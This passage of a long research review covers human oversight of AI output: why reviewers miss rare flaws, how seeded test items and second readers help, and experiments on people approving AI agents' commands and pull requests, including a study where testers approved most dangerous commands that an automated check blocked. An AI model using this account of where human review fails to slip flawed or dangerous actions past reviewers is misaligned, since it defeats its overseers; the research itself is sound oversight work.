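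Misses usually cost more than false alarms, and the rule can take this into account. The required likelihood ratio becomes

(1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

If one output in ten is flawed and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio is 9 × 1/9 = 1, and the best miss rate returns to 16%. If one output in a hundred is flawed, a miss would have to be 99 times as bad to keep the ratio at 1.

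Real searchers seem to behave somewhat like an ideal searcher. As tools became rarer, Fleck and Mitroff's group without a correction key missed an average of 10%, 19% and 31% of them, with average false-alarm rates of 0.70%, 0.22% and 0.06%. These averages imply a sensitivity of about 3.7 at all three levels of rarity. An ideal searcher who had that sensitivity and weighed misses and false alarms equally would miss about 3%, 10% and 20% of tools. The group's miss rate therefore rose by 21 points, compared with 17 for the ideal searcher.

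The match may be partly luck. The lowest false-alarm rate represents only about six false alarms, and the experimenters had told people that it was imperative not to miss a tool, so they hadn't asked them to treat misses and false alarms as equally bad. Many of the misses were also slips that people could correct when allowed to, which doesn't fit the careful weighing of evidence that the formula describes.

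The radiologists in the clinic were much more willing to flag. At a prevalence of 1%, their criterion would be ideal if missing a cancer were about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. High stakes can evidently offset part of the effect of low prevalence, but perhaps not all of it. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets earned larger rewards than others. When reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger influence. A company that tells its raters how harmful a miss would be should therefore expect some improvement, but the raters may still miss too many flaws.

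### When rarity makes people less strict

In some tasks, rarity has the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time into categories with no sharp boundary, without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people began to include milder cases in it. A rater who rarely sees a serious error might likewise start to count clumsy phrasing as one.

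Much of this effect seems to depend on feedback. In the combined data, people shifted towards a strict criterion by about one standard deviation more when they were told after every item whether they had been right. Most of the time they are told that they were right to report nothing, and from this they learn how rare targets are. In separate experiments on road hazards and on cancerous blood cells, rarity made people stricter only when they received feedback.

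Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still found a large effect, but they told people before each set how common targets would be. Knowing that targets are rare may matter more than how people learn it. AI raters seldom find out whether they were right, which could protect them from the effect for a while, though probably less so if they have used the same reliable model for months.

### Separating rarity, time on task and the run itself

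Most experiments on rare targets don't separate the effects of rarity, time on task and long runs without a target. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, the set in which tools appeared least often had 1,000 displays, while the set in which they appeared most often had 200. The longer set also had much longer runs without a tool.

Time on task may matter less for AI review than older research on vigilance suggests. Evans and colleagues point out that in those experiments a signal could come and go while the observer's attention wandered, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist dismisses it. A chatbot's answer also stays on the screen until the rater dismisses it. Peltier and Becker measured how well 141 students kept up their attention over a 15-minute letter task. The students' scores correlated with their accuracy in finding both rare targets (0.29) and common ones (0.21),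 but the ability to stay alert accounted for less than a tenth of the differences in accuracy between people.

The effect of a run of good outputs is hard to separate from the effect of a low flaw rate, because the run can lower a reviewer's estimate of that rate. Recent items seem to influence the estimate strongly, since Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst of frequent targets wears off over a few dozen trials.

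An experiment could separately vary how common flaws are, how late in the session a flaw appears, and how many good outputs come just before it. Each rater would judge 200 outputs, of which either 10 or 40 are flawed. The researchers would place one test flaw at position 41 and another at position 181, each after a run of either 3 or 15 good outputs. To keep the run length from changing the flaw rate, they would move the earlier flaws without adding or removing any. In the 10-flaw session, for example, the first 40 outputs would always contain two flaws, with the later one at position 37 for a short run and position 25 for a long one. In the 40-flaw session, the first 40 outputs would always contain eight flaws, spread over the first 37 outputs for a short run and the first 25 for a long one.

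The researchers would counterbalance the test flaws across the conditions. More misses in the 10-flaw sessions would then show an effect of rarity, more misses at position 181 would show an effect of time, and more misses after a run of 15 good outputs would show an effect of the run. Some raters would instead see a corrected version of the test output, so that the researchers could measure the false-alarm rate and tell whether the raters' criterion or sensitivity had changed. Giving half the raters a rest just before position 181 would help to distinguish the effect of fatigue from the effect of what raters had learned about the flaw rate.

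Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 30% to 40% would take about 350 test flaws on each side of a comparison, or 700 in all. Each rater supplies two, so about 350 raters would be enough for each main effect. More would be needed for the corrected versions and for testing whether a long run does more harm late in a session.

### Remedies that failed

Researchers have tried to make people search for longer by forcing them to wait before answering, penalizing quick answers, and showing half of a display a second before the rest. None of these methods reliably removed the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) also reports that people did not search more thoroughly when an eye tracker showed them which parts of the screen they had not yet looked at. A company that disables its "approve" button for five seconds may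 therefore make raters wait without getting them to check more.

Changing the question worked better at first. When one team asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was present, the prevalence effect vanished. But with this method people pick an item in every display, and the vast majority of displays have no target. When another team then asked whether the chosen item was really a target, the effect returned. Asking a reviewer of AI outputs to name the weakest claim in every answer could still be useful if a separate check, such as looking up the source, then shows whether the claim is wrong.

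False feedback also raises detection. Peltier and Becker describe an experiment in which researchers told people, after 20% of their correct rejections, that they had missed a target. Both hits and false alarms increased. Raters who discovered the deception would also have good reason to distrust all later feedback.

It may be easier to choose reviewers who are already good at finding rare flaws. In Peltier and Becker's data, accuracy on common targets correlated with accuracy on rare ones at 0.67, far more strongly than vigilance did. A company could therefore learn a lot about a candidate from a short batch in which half the outputs are flawed, although this would need testing on AI outputs.

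### Adding targets that the researchers know about

A seeded item is an item with a known answer, often a known flaw, placed among the real ones. Chen and Howe describe an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues with X-rays of luggage. People searched 1,000 images, of which 2% contained a target, and received no feedback. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images among these. Half the images in the bursts contained a target, and people received feedback on them. People then missed no more targets in the 2% stretches than in the bursts, but they also raised more false alarms, so sensitivity stayed about the same. The bursts added 400 images to a search for 20 real targets.

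Two later studies, one of cervical cancer screeners and one of newly trained airport screeners, found that bursts also improved sensitivity. The airport screeners worked through five sets of bags, with many banned objects only in the fourth. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that they did better in that set and that the improvement carried over to the fifth. Some of the later improvement could be due to practice.

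Airports already use a version of this during live screening. Many countries require a system that projects an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a traveler's bag and tells screeners who spot it that it was artificial. The system is mainly used to train and monitor screeners, and in the United States those whose monthly results fall too low must retrain. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners at airports with the system detected more threats than those at airports without it, and screeners found the work more engaging. Other differences between the airports could explain the higher detection, and the performance data are classified.

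### Seeds help with flaws that resemble them

Becker and colleagues tested whether seeds work when they are scattered through the task. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among L shapes in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Some students also saw a burst of 50 extra displays halfway through, half of them with a T. Others saw 50 extra displays scattered through the task, all with a T. Students received feedback only on the extra displays. Both arrangements raised the share of real targets that students found, and the researchers detected no difference in benefit between them.

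The next experiment had two targets, a T among Ls and an O among Qs. When all the seeds contained a T, students became better at finding real Ts but no better at finding real Os, and the reverse held when all the seeds contained an O. The benefit for each target grew with its share of the seeds. An eye-tracking experiment suggested why. With seeds, the share of targets that people never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, and they looked first at shapes resembling the more frequently seeded target. They did not look at significantly more shapes before giving up.

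In a final experiment with 81 students, some received feedback on the seeds and others could not tell seeds from real displays. Seeds helped both groups. Overall, detection of the frequently seeded target rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other target rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance. Becker and colleagues conclude that seeds work mainly by making targets seem more common. This is reasonable, but the experiment varied feedback, not how common students believed the targets were.

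They also recommend feedback because the students who received it found more targets overall, 75.1% against 68.0%. But the gap did not differ reliably between blocks with seeds and blocks without them, even though nobody received feedback in the blocks without seeds. Some of the gap may therefore come from chance differences between the two groups of students.

An earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues also found that the resemblance between common and rare targets matters. According to Chen and Howe, people found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently, but a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

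### Seeded items or a second reader

With double reading, two people judge each item and a third often settles disagreements. If each reader independently misses 30% of flaws, only 9% of flaws will get past both. But readers tend to miss the same ones. If half the flaws are easy and each reader independently misses 10% of them, while half are hard and each independently misses 50%, a single reader still misses 30% overall, but 13% of flaws get past both.

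Wolfe and colleagues found little benefit from a second searcher, but Kunar reports that two readers missed fewer cancers than one in an experiment on mammograms. Pairs in the same room were better than single readers at telling cancers from healthy tissue. Pairs working separately were no better at this, though they were more willing to report a cancer. Both arrangements would require a company to pay two people to rate each output.

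Chen and Howe asked whether seeding would be a better use of that second person's time. In one arrangement, two students searched every image and a reviewer settled disagreements. In the other, one student searched each image, and the time saved went to extra images that always contained a target, called catch trials. Adding about 71 catch trials for every 100 real images raised the share with a target from 4% to 44%. The researchers told the students about the catch trials beforehand.

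Catch trials probably led to more hits than double reading, with odds of about 9 to 1 in both experiments, but they also led to more false alarms. With shapes designed to look like tumors, false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity was no better than with double reading. Chen and Howe therefore advise against a clinical trial. The study had only seven pairs of initial searchers in each experiment and no group of single readers without catch trials.

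The result is less discouraging for AI review. The criterion shifted even though the students knew about the catch trials, so a company wouldn't have to hide from its raters that it had planted flaws. A false alarm also does much less harm when it leads to a second look at a chatbot's answer than when it leads to a recall for a possible cancer.

### Seeding AI outputs when the kinds of flaw are unknown

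The overall flaw rate of AI outputs can be misleading, because each kind of flaw, such as an invented citation or a missing warning, may be much rarer than the total. A model with errors in 10% of its outputs could have a hundred kinds of error that each appear in one output in a thousand. In a baggage-screening game with 78 banned items, players found 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Reviewers of AI outputs may also face kinds of mistake that nobody has seen before, whereas airport screeners know to look for guns and radiologists know what tumors tend to look like.

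People miss rare targets even more often when the targets are vaguely defined. *How did I miss that?* describes an experiment in which people looked both for specific objects and for anything belonging to certain categories. When the category targets were the rarer kind, people missed 37.5% of them and 5% of the specific ones. When both kinds were equally common, people missed 23% of the category targets and 9% of the specific ones. Raters told to "flag anything wrong with this answer" are also looking for a very broad category.

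People can also overlook something conspicuous if they aren't looking for it. In *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, Wolfe (2016) recalls placing a picture of a gorilla in a chest scan that radiologists were checking for lung cancer. Only 4 of 24 reported it. If a company seeds only wrong numbers, its reviewers may get good at checking numbers and pay less attention to whether the answer omits a dangerous side effect. The loss might be smaller for text, because reading doesn't rely on shapes and colors as these searches do.

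A wider mix of seeds should help with more kinds of flaw, but each kind would then appear less often. Looking for several things at once can also make a search less efficient. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reports that people searching for two colors wasted more time on objects of neither color. Becker and colleagues think that training on varied weapons, such as guns, knives and bombs, might improve detection of weapons in general, but nobody has shown this with seeds. For now, a company would do best to draw its seeds from flaws that users and audits have recently found, and to change them as its models change. It could also give seeds to only half its reviewers, then use later audits to see whether they catch more unseeded kinds of flaw than the other half.

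The company also has to decide how many seeds to use. If 1,000 real outputs include 10 flawed ones, adding 100 flawed seeds raises the flaw rate from 1% to 10%. Reaching 50% would take 980 seeds and nearly double the work. If a rater with a sensitivity of 2 adopts the criterion that minimizes total errors at a 10% flaw rate, misses among the real flaws fall from about 9 to 5.4, and false alarms rise from less than 1 to about 18. Catching each additional flaw therefore means nearly five more false alarms and 28 more seeds to rate, which is worthwhile for medical advice but not for movie recommendations.

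Scattering the seeded flaws makes sense because the effect of a burst fades quickly. Feedback should probably cover only the seeded flaws, especially those the reviewer missed. Also confirming hundreds of correct approvals would teach reviewers that flaws are rare, which could strengthen the effect the seeding is meant to weaken.

Seeding whole outputs is safer than inserting an error into a real one. Wolfe describes how finding one target can make people more likely to miss another in the same image, so a reviewer who spots the planted error might overlook a real one beside it. Seeded outputs also have to stay out of the real results. Evans and colleagues gave their added mammograms fictitious names and blocked them from official interpretation. A company would have to remove seeded outputs from its training data and make sure a seeded command in an approval prompt can't run if the user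 says "yes".

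## Controlled experiments with people reviewing AI outputs

Two experiments have tested how a run of good AI outputs affects people's review of later ones, and their results seem to conflict. In one, people who began with three correct AI suggestions caught as many later errors as people who began with three wrong ones. In the other, people who had already answered 50 or more harmless approval prompts refused a dangerous command far less often than people who saw it early in a session. Both results may be right, because the runs differed greatly in length and the people were doing very different tasks.

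### Three correct tables or three wrong ones

In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, all 2,784 participants saw the same three tables first. The AI's figures for these tables were all correct for a random half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then saw the remaining seven tables in random order, with four wrong figures and three correct ones. Any difference between the two groups on those seven tables must therefore come from the AI's accuracy on the first three or from chance.

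The two groups showed no meaningful difference in misses, false alarms or accuracy on the last seven tables. People who had started with three errors raised slightly more false alarms, possibly by chance. Leaving out participants who gave the same answer to all ten tables didn't change the result.

Beck and colleagues suggest that people either arrived with firm beliefs about AI that three tables couldn't change, or checked every table afresh. Alternatively, the first three tables may have had an effect that quickly wore off. Anyone who had come to trust the AI soon had a reason to stop, because four of the next seven tables contained an error. There was a 57% chance that the first of those seven contained one and an 86% chance that at least one of the first two did.

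Suppose the three correct tables made people 10 points more likely to miss the first error that followed, but did not affect the other three errors. The average miss rate would rise by only 2.5 points. If miss rates varied between people with a standard deviation of about 30 points, an experiment of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 3 points, so it could easily fail to detect a smaller one. Analyzing only the fourth table would be a better test, but the software did not record the order in which each person saw the tables.

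The experiment is therefore good evidence that three items do not create a strong, lasting first impression. It provides little evidence about long runs or rare flaws, because even the group with the good start saw four errors in ten tables.

The type of error mattered far more than the opening tables. Participants caught 82% of misspelled values, such as a figure with two digits confused, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the reporting rules, even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. One correct figure, in a table from BlackBerry, looked wrong to people who didn't know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and 79% of participants flagged it as an error.

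Spending longer on the task may have helped a little. The raw correlation between time and accuracy was below 0.04, but in the regression, which adjusted for other differences between participants, slower participants were more accurate and missed fewer errors. Extra time and better question wording won't help reviewers much if they don't know the rule.

People who liked AI also missed more errors. About 44% of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation a week earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey. The more skeptical half of this group flagged more figures, both wrong and right, and was more accurate overall. Participants who hadn't taken the survey performed much like the less skeptical half.

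The skeptics' higher accuracy may partly reflect the design of the task. With four errors in seven tables, flagging everything would score 57% and approving everything 43%, so a general lean towards "Incorrect" raised accuracy. The same lean would lower accuracy in a job where 95% of outputs are good, although the skeptics would probably still miss fewer flaws. The study also didn't assign attitudes at random, so changing a reviewer's attitude might not change their performance.

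### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a study described to them only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

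Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The other two numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

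Testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that got past the automated check, or about 5%. Having people like these testers review what the check let through would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands that the check missed seem to have been hard for people to catch too.

Anthropic doesn't report false-alarm rates for this experiment, meaning how often the testers or the check refused harmless commands. The results also appeared in an article announcing that the automated check would become the default, so the company had an interest in the outcome. Still, only a very large flaw in the experiment could explain away a 75-point gap.

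Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a change that is more relevant to the question of runs. If their sensitivity stayed the same, their criterion for refusing rose by about 0.7 standard deviations. But without false-alarm rates, nobody can tell whether they became more reluctant to refuse or stopped reading.

Testers approved 83% of dangerous commands even before they had been through a long run of harmless ones. Even if the run caused the whole decline in detection, it added 12 percentage points to a miss rate that was already very high.

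### Did the testers become less careful?

Anthropic says that the dangerous command came "partway through" the session, but not whether it chose the position at random. The position matters because testers who click quickly get through more prompts. Suppose 72% of testers read their prompts and refuse 17% of dangerous commands, while the other 28% click through and refuse 5%. If the dangerous command appeared after half an hour, and only the fast clickers had reached 50 prompts by then, the results would match the published figures of 17% early, 5% late and 13.6% overall, even though no tester had become less careful.

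Harder commands late in the session are a less likely explanation. The automated check blocked about the same share of commands throughout the session, so the late commands were probably about as recognizable as the early ones. Different kinds of tester may still have encountered the early and late commands.

Random placement would show whether testers get worse over a session, but not why. After 50 prompts, a tester has spent more time working, practiced the same click 50 times and learned that dangerous commands are rare. The experiment had no group that saw bad commands earlier in the session, which would help separate these explanations. If testers who had met five bad commands among their first 50 prompts still refused only 5% of later ones, the run of good commands would not explain the low rate. If they refused 17%, fatigue would not explain it.

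### Three items or fifty

The difference in run length alone could explain why the two experiments got different results. If refusals fell steadily from 17% to 5% over about 50 prompts, they fell by about a quarter of a percentage point per prompt, or 0.7 points over three prompts. The emissions experiment was too small to detect such a change.

A steady fall over dozens of prompts, though, doesn't look much like the effect of each judgment influencing the next. In the data from asylum courts and baseball, that influence came mostly from the previous decision, so three items should have been enough to produce it. If the testers did change, the cause was more likely something slower, such as fatigue, a clicking habit or a growing belief that the prompts were always harmless.

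Experiments of intermediate length have found only small effects. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, showed 359 people the same 40 blurred photographs, each with a box that an AI had supposedly drawn around a face. People had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. For one group, 80% of the boxes were right in the first half and 40% in the second. Another group got the reverse, and a third got 60% throughout.

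The order slightly affected how closely people's answers agreed with the AI's boxes, and had small, inconsistent effects on their accuracy. In a second experiment, the good and bad halves were separate sessions, and people believed that the AI had been updated in between. Order then had no detectable effect on agreement. These results are reassuring, but even the good half contained four wrong boxes out of 20, so nobody went through a long run without an error. The measures also covered the whole task, which could have diluted an increase in late misses, as in the emissions experiment.

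*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) is less relevant than it looks. In the study, 21 students each labeled 200 tweets in two rounds. Accuracy rose from 90% in the first round to 92% in the second for students who saw labels suggested by a fixed AI model. It fell from 84% to 82% for students who saw suggestions from a model that kept learning during the second round, and from 74% to 68% for students without suggestions.

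The students' accuracy is only weak evidence that they stayed careful after a hundred mostly correct suggestions. It was measured on 60 test tweets, where 97% of the first group's suggestions and 94% of the second's were right, so the first group saw about two wrong suggestions and the second about four. A student could have started accepting every wrong label without much change in the score. The researchers also removed a student who averaged less than a second per tweet and accepted almost every suggestion. That makes sense when building a dataset, but it discards the clearest case of someone approving without looking.

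### Reviewing as the job or as an interruption

Participants in the emissions experiment caught about four in five obvious errors in the tables, while the testers caught about one in six clearly dangerous commands, even early in the session. Much of this difference is probably due to the tasks. The participants only had to decide whether each figure was correct, while the testers were there to work on code and the approval prompts interrupted them.

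The comparison is rough because reading a number and judging a shell command require different knowledge. The incentives also differed, since approving everything meant failing at the emissions task but could let testers finish the coding sooner. The testers also had less to lose than a programmer whose own files were at risk, because nothing in the test environment belonged to them.

A long run of good outputs could also do more harm when reviewing them interrupts other work. People whose job requires reading each item will probably keep reading after 50 good ones, while people who want to get back to other work have a reason to stop as soon as reading seems unnecessary. Researchers could test this by giving the same series of commands to people hired to review them and to people hired to build something with the agent. A steeper decline in reading among the second group would show that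 the setting matters as well as the run.

### Expectations formed beforehand

The attitude survey gives some support to Beck and colleagues' suggestion that people arrive with firm beliefs about AI. Answers given a week earlier predicted misses, while the opening tables did not. The tutorial may also have weakened the effect of the opening tables. Everyone had already seen two examples in it, one with a correct figure and one with a wrong one, so they knew from the start that the AI made mistakes.

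Testers who had used a coding agent before may have expected its prompts to be harmless, because in ordinary use nearly all of them are, and users approve almost all of them. This expectation could explain why testers approved most dangerous commands even early on. It can't explain a further decline in rejections during the session, unless the testers who got through the most prompts were also the most trusting.

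First impressions mattered in an experiment reported in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021). People had to decide whether cooks in videos were following a list of kitchen rules, using an AI tool that searched the videos for particular actions and objects. Everyone received the same rules, but some people started with rules involving things the tool recognized well, and others with rules that exposed its weaknesses.

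People who saw the tool's strengths first judged its abilities more accurately, but they relied on it more and made significantly more errors. People who saw its weaknesses first underestimated the tool and made fewer errors because they relied more on themselves. This suggests that people can know how good an AI is in general without knowing when to check it.

Pesenti and colleagues note that people in the cooking experiment chose which videos to inspect and could not correct the AI's answers. Someone who saw the tool's strengths first might have checked fewer videos and so seen fewer of its mistakes. In the emissions task, every participant saw all ten figures, whatever they thought of the AI. A first impression may do more damage when it affects what people look at than when it only affects how they judge what they are shown.

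Familiarity with the subject may matter too. Nourani and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a bad first impression lowered trust among people who knew the subject, while newcomers adjusted their trust as they saw more results. Most crowd workers are newcomers to emissions reporting, so the three opening tables might have had a stronger effect on accountants.

One possible response to these findings is to show reviewers an AI's mistakes before they start. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested something similar, an exercise in which people looked for a system's weaknesses before using it. The paper reports no support for its original hypotheses about the exercise and warns that showing people weaknesses may lead them to rely on a system too little. A company worried mainly about missed errors might accept that, but reviewers who distrust everything will also waste time on good outputs.

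### Learning from outcomes

People's ability to learn from a series of AI outputs may depend on whether they see which ones succeeded. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram. People guessed whether each attempt would succeed, saw the result, and then saw a summary of the AI's performance after all ten. They then said how much they would pay to use the AI on further diagrams, each worth $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid was $0.27 after one error in ten, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

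People do respond to an AI's record when they can see it clearly, but not by much. If they had expected the same success rate to continue and had bid their expected winnings, they would have offered $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25, a drop of 20 cents. Their actual bids fell by 6 cents. The experiment measured willingness to use the AI, not the ability to catch its errors. Someone could pay less for a tool without checking its output more carefully.

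Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, compared feedback about outcomes with explanations of how the AI worked. Their 1,511 participants predicted how likely couples from a speed-dating event were to want a second date, then revised each prediction after seeing the AI's. The researchers measured trust by how far people moved:

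weight of advice = (revised prediction − first prediction) / (AI's prediction − first prediction)

Someone who starts at 40%, sees the AI predict 60% and moves to 55% has a weight of 0.75. A weight above 1 means the person went past the AI's prediction, and a negative weight means they moved away from it.

Learning the outcome after each prediction raised trust more reliably than explanations did, but it made people only slightly more accurate. Some people moved their own predictions past the AI's, and others moved theirs away from it. People who followed the AI and then learned that their own first prediction had been better trusted it significantly less on later couples and often went against its advice. Feedback therefore made people respond to the AI's recent record, but it didn't make them much better at telling good advice from bad.

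Trust built up in this way could make errors easier to miss. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), people solved 30 problems in a row. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct one, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors who disagreed with an incorrect AI diagnosis switched to it 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% of the time when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct AI diagnoses that differed from their own when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

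This is close to the mechanism that would make a run of good outputs dangerous, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled the answers of different people, so the gap between 26% and 8% could exist because the more trusting doctors accepted more errors from the start. The sample was also small, with roughly 170 incorrect diagnoses in all (20 doctors solved 30 problems each, and the AI was wrong on about 29% of them). A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to an AI that was right ten times in a row or one that was right half the time, then show everyone the same incorrect diagnosis.

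Each time the testers approved a harmless command, the work went on and nothing bad happened, whereas the emissions participants had no comparable outcomes to learn from. The testers may have come to believe that approving is safe, although earlier harmless commands don't show whether the next one is safe. If so, a run of good outputs would do more harm when people see what happens after they approve than when they only fill in a form.

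### Making "no" cost more

In the emissions experiment, a random half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they clicked "Incorrect". They flagged fewer figures as a result. In a simple comparison of the two groups, they missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms, as one would expect if people needed stronger evidence before taking on the extra work. Beck and colleagues' 2026 published version presents the increase in accepted errors as one of two main findings.

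The effect on accuracy is less clear. In the simple comparison, people who had to enter a value were slightly more accurate, at 68% against 66% (*p* = 0.028). In the regression, which adjusted for demographics, attitudes and time spent, accuracy didn't change significantly. The experiment made a dozen such comparisons between groups, so one *p*-value of 0.028 is weak evidence. But typing takes time, so adjusting for time in the regression could remove part of the effect. It seems safest to conclude that the requirement reduced flagging and left accuracy about the same. Stable accuracy is not reassuring when flaws are rare, because a drop in false alarms can offset a rise in missed flaws.

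Beck and colleagues recommend giving the two steps to different people, so that one group judges the figures and another corrects those flagged. Reviewers then can't save themselves work by approving a figure. However, the second group sees only flagged figures, so it can't correct errors that the first group approved. A cheaper option would be to make both answers take similar effort, for example by having reviewers click on the cell that supports their answer whether they choose "Correct" or "Incorrect".

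Approval prompts often have the same imbalance. Approving lets the agent carry on, while a reviewer who refuses may have to work out what it should do instead. The emissions result suggests that this extra work would discourage refusals even among people who had noticed something odd. An interface could reduce the work by having the agent propose a safer alternative after a refusal, though the experiment did not test this.

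### Paying for accuracy

Half the emissions participants could earn a £0.75 bonus if they finished among the most accurate 10%. They flagged slightly more figures than the other half, both correctly and incorrectly, but were no more accurate. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been trying their best, or may have thought the bonus was too small or too hard to win.

The bonus was small, so the result doesn't show that pay has no effect on review. Someone with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence, about 4% of the £1.95 that everyone received. A payment for each error caught might work better, and a penalty for false alarms could discourage people from flagging everything. But pay can't give people knowledge they lack, so it would probably do little to help them find the rule violations that only 31% of participants caught.

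### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People who lean towards whatever the AI suggests could be asked to give their own answer first. According to Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues tested this along with two other ways of making people think: delaying the AI's recommendation, and letting people choose whether to see it. Together these measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the versions that worked best, so a company that chose its review form by user satisfaction might well reject the most effective ones.

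AI advice influences people even when they have already formed their own answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested people who assessed pathology images, first alone and then with AI advice. The average weight of advice was 0.51, meaning they moved about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's. Averaging the two estimates is best if the person and the AI are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, but moving halfway is a problem when the advice is badly wrong.

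A small experiment with teachers had more encouraging results. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience score 12 instructional videos on ten qualities, then look at an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the raters that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors.

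The raters disagreed with 44% of the planted wrong scores and 10% of the correct ones. These rates imply a sensitivity of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7, so the raters were fairly reluctant to challenge the AI. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They revised only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted score, and 17% of those revisions moved towards the wrong value, which is about 11 of 312 ratings (3.5%).

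Giving a score before seeing the AI's can therefore protect a rater's final score even when the rater doesn't spot the AI's error. But Dong and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's scores from the start, so we don't know how many ratings the planted errors would have changed without this step. People who rarely revise their first score will also ignore good advice.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer may work less well when the task is to write something. Ashktorab and colleagues had 34 people answer questions about company documents with the help of an AI that sometimes invented facts. In one version, people wrote their own answer before seeing the AI's. This and two other prompts to think improved the overall quality of the answers but didn't significantly reduce the harm from invented facts. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's to it, even where the two conflicted.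 A form that accepts only one figure or verdict would at least force people to choose between the two answers.

Helping people use an AI's correct answers is easier than helping them catch its wrong ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people questions an AI was unsure about, along with its two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. This help raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were right, but by only 5.3 points where they were wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. The AI alone scored 37.7%, so adding people barely improved on its accuracy.

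Slowing people down had mixed results in the research on rare targets, but Srinivasan and Thomason found that doing it selectively reduced over-reliance on AI. Laypeople answering science questions had to wait ten seconds before giving a final answer whenever their trust was above 8 out of 10, with an on-screen prompt to consider the AI's advice carefully. In other experiments, showing people reasons the AI might be wrong also helped when their trust was high, but it helped less when they saw such reasons every time.

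These pauses depended on people rating their trust after every problem, because the researchers couldn't predict trust well from behavior alone. Asking a programmer for a rating after each command would add another interruption. The pause experiment also had only about 30 people per group and lasted 30 problems, which is too short to show whether people learn to wait out the ten seconds without thinking.

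When reviewers check figures, deciding first can also make agreeing and disagreeing take the same amount of typing, if they enter the value they find in the table before the AI's figure appears. But reviewers then do the work that the AI was supposed to save. A company could use this method on a random tenth of its items and the quicker form on the rest. If reviewers disagree with the AI on 8% of figures when they decide first but flag only 5% on the quicker form, the company should suspect that reviewers are missing errors on the quicker form, and can check the disputed figures to find out.

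## Records from deployed review systems and rating datasets

Records from working review systems cover months of decisions about real projects, far longer than any experiment on AI review. Researchers can use them to find that people approve more outputs over time, but usually can't tell whether people also miss more flaws, because the records seldom show which outputs were flawed.

### Seven months of code review

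On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, a person or an AI agent proposes a change by opening a pull request, which someone usually reviews before the change becomes part of the project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied human reviews of agents' pull requests over 207 days in 2025. They focused on 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests.

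Reviewers can approve a pull request, request changes, or only comment. The table compares the first tenth of people's reviews with the last tenth. The comment-only figures are the total minus approvals and change requests.

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comment only | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
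| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

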